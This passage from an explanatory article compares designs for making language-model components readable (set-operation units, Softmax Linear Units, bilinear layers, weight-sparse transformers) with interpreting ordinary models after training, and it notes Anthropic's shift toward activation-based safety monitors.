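In the decorrelated model, the attention head that attends to "bigger" adds 2.9 to the score for "than", and the two feed-forward units that respond to comparatives add 2.9 and 1.9. The same three components raised the score for "than" in every comparative sentence that Oskin tried. Most of the reduction came before decorrelation, which mainly moved some of the computation from attention to feed-forward units with recognizable roles. Explanations of predictions became shorter, although descriptions of the units became longer.

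"Than" is a favourable case, but when the model continues "They will never" with "be", the score is spread over hundreds of components even after decorrelation. A spread of 1,200 components also doesn't mean that an ordinary model needs them all, since Oskin's September searches typically found sets of about eight that were enough. Short explanations are easier to find for some words in the set-operation model, but a GELU model may have them too.

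### Other readable designs

Oskin's units are one of several attempts to make the parts of a network readable. An early example is the Softmax Linear Unit, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. It multiplies each unit's sum by its softmax weight, which is greatest for the largest sums in the layer. In a layer with two units and sums of 3 and 1, the outputs would be 2.64 and 0.12, so the stronger unit reduces the weaker one's output to almost nothing. This makes the network less likely to spread a feature over many units. According to Oskin, more units became interpretable at first glance with little loss in performance, but Elhage and colleagues warned that the change could hide other features.

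Bilinear layers, which Michael Pearce and colleagues studied in 2025, remove the activation function and multiply two weighted sums. Each output is then a sum of squares with positive or negative coefficients. For example, the product ab equals ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². A researcher can use standard algebra to find these terms from the trained weights without running the model on any text, which isn't possible with a GELU layer. The researcher still has to work out what each squared term represents. Oskin reports that bilinear layers performed competitively with ordinary layers of the same size.

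OpenAI researchers tried a different constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), forcing most of a model's weights to be zero so that each unit had only a few connections. They then isolated the parts of the model responsible for simple tasks. Sparser weights made these parts easier to follow but the model less capable. Larger models reduced this trade-off, but they were still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

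Each operand in a set operation still depends on all 768 numbers in the token's vector. Sparse weights address this problem by limiting which numbers a unit uses, but the unit still combines them with an ordinary threshold. Nothing obvious prevents a designer from using both constraints, although the losses in performance might add up.

### The case for interpreting ordinary models

The alternative is to leave the architecture alone and explain the finished model. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin objects that such explanations come from a separate tool that may be wrong about the model. They also depend on debatable settings and have to be redone whenever the model changes.

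Set operations avoid these problems for the formula but not for the operands. Someone still has to work out what A and B respond to, usually from examples. The answer also depends on debatable settings, since many more units became nameable once Oskin added the tuned lens. Further training can also change what an operand detects while its formula stays the same. The design saves the work of discovering how two operands combine, but this is little work for the many pairs that turn out to be plain gates.

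Interpretation after training also has the practical advantage of working on existing models. A company that wants to understand its best model can't replace the feed-forward layers without retraining the model and accepting any resulting loss in performance. Oskin acknowledges that ordinary transformers probably have much of the structure found in the July models, and that measures such as the number of readers per concept also apply to them.

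However, complete explanations of ordinary models have been hard to obtain. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic said that the company's interpretability team would focus less on fully explaining how networks work and more on safety research that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text had proved more tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, although the team does not yet trust them as a main safeguard.

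That experience can support either approach. If full explanations are so difficult to recover, there is more reason to build models that need less explaining. But a monitor only has to recognize the states that matter, which doesn't require a formula for every unit. To compete with monitors, a readable architecture would have to reveal something they miss, with a loss in performance that developers would accept. Oskin's measurements stop at 125 million parameters, so the size of that loss in a commercially useful model is unknown.
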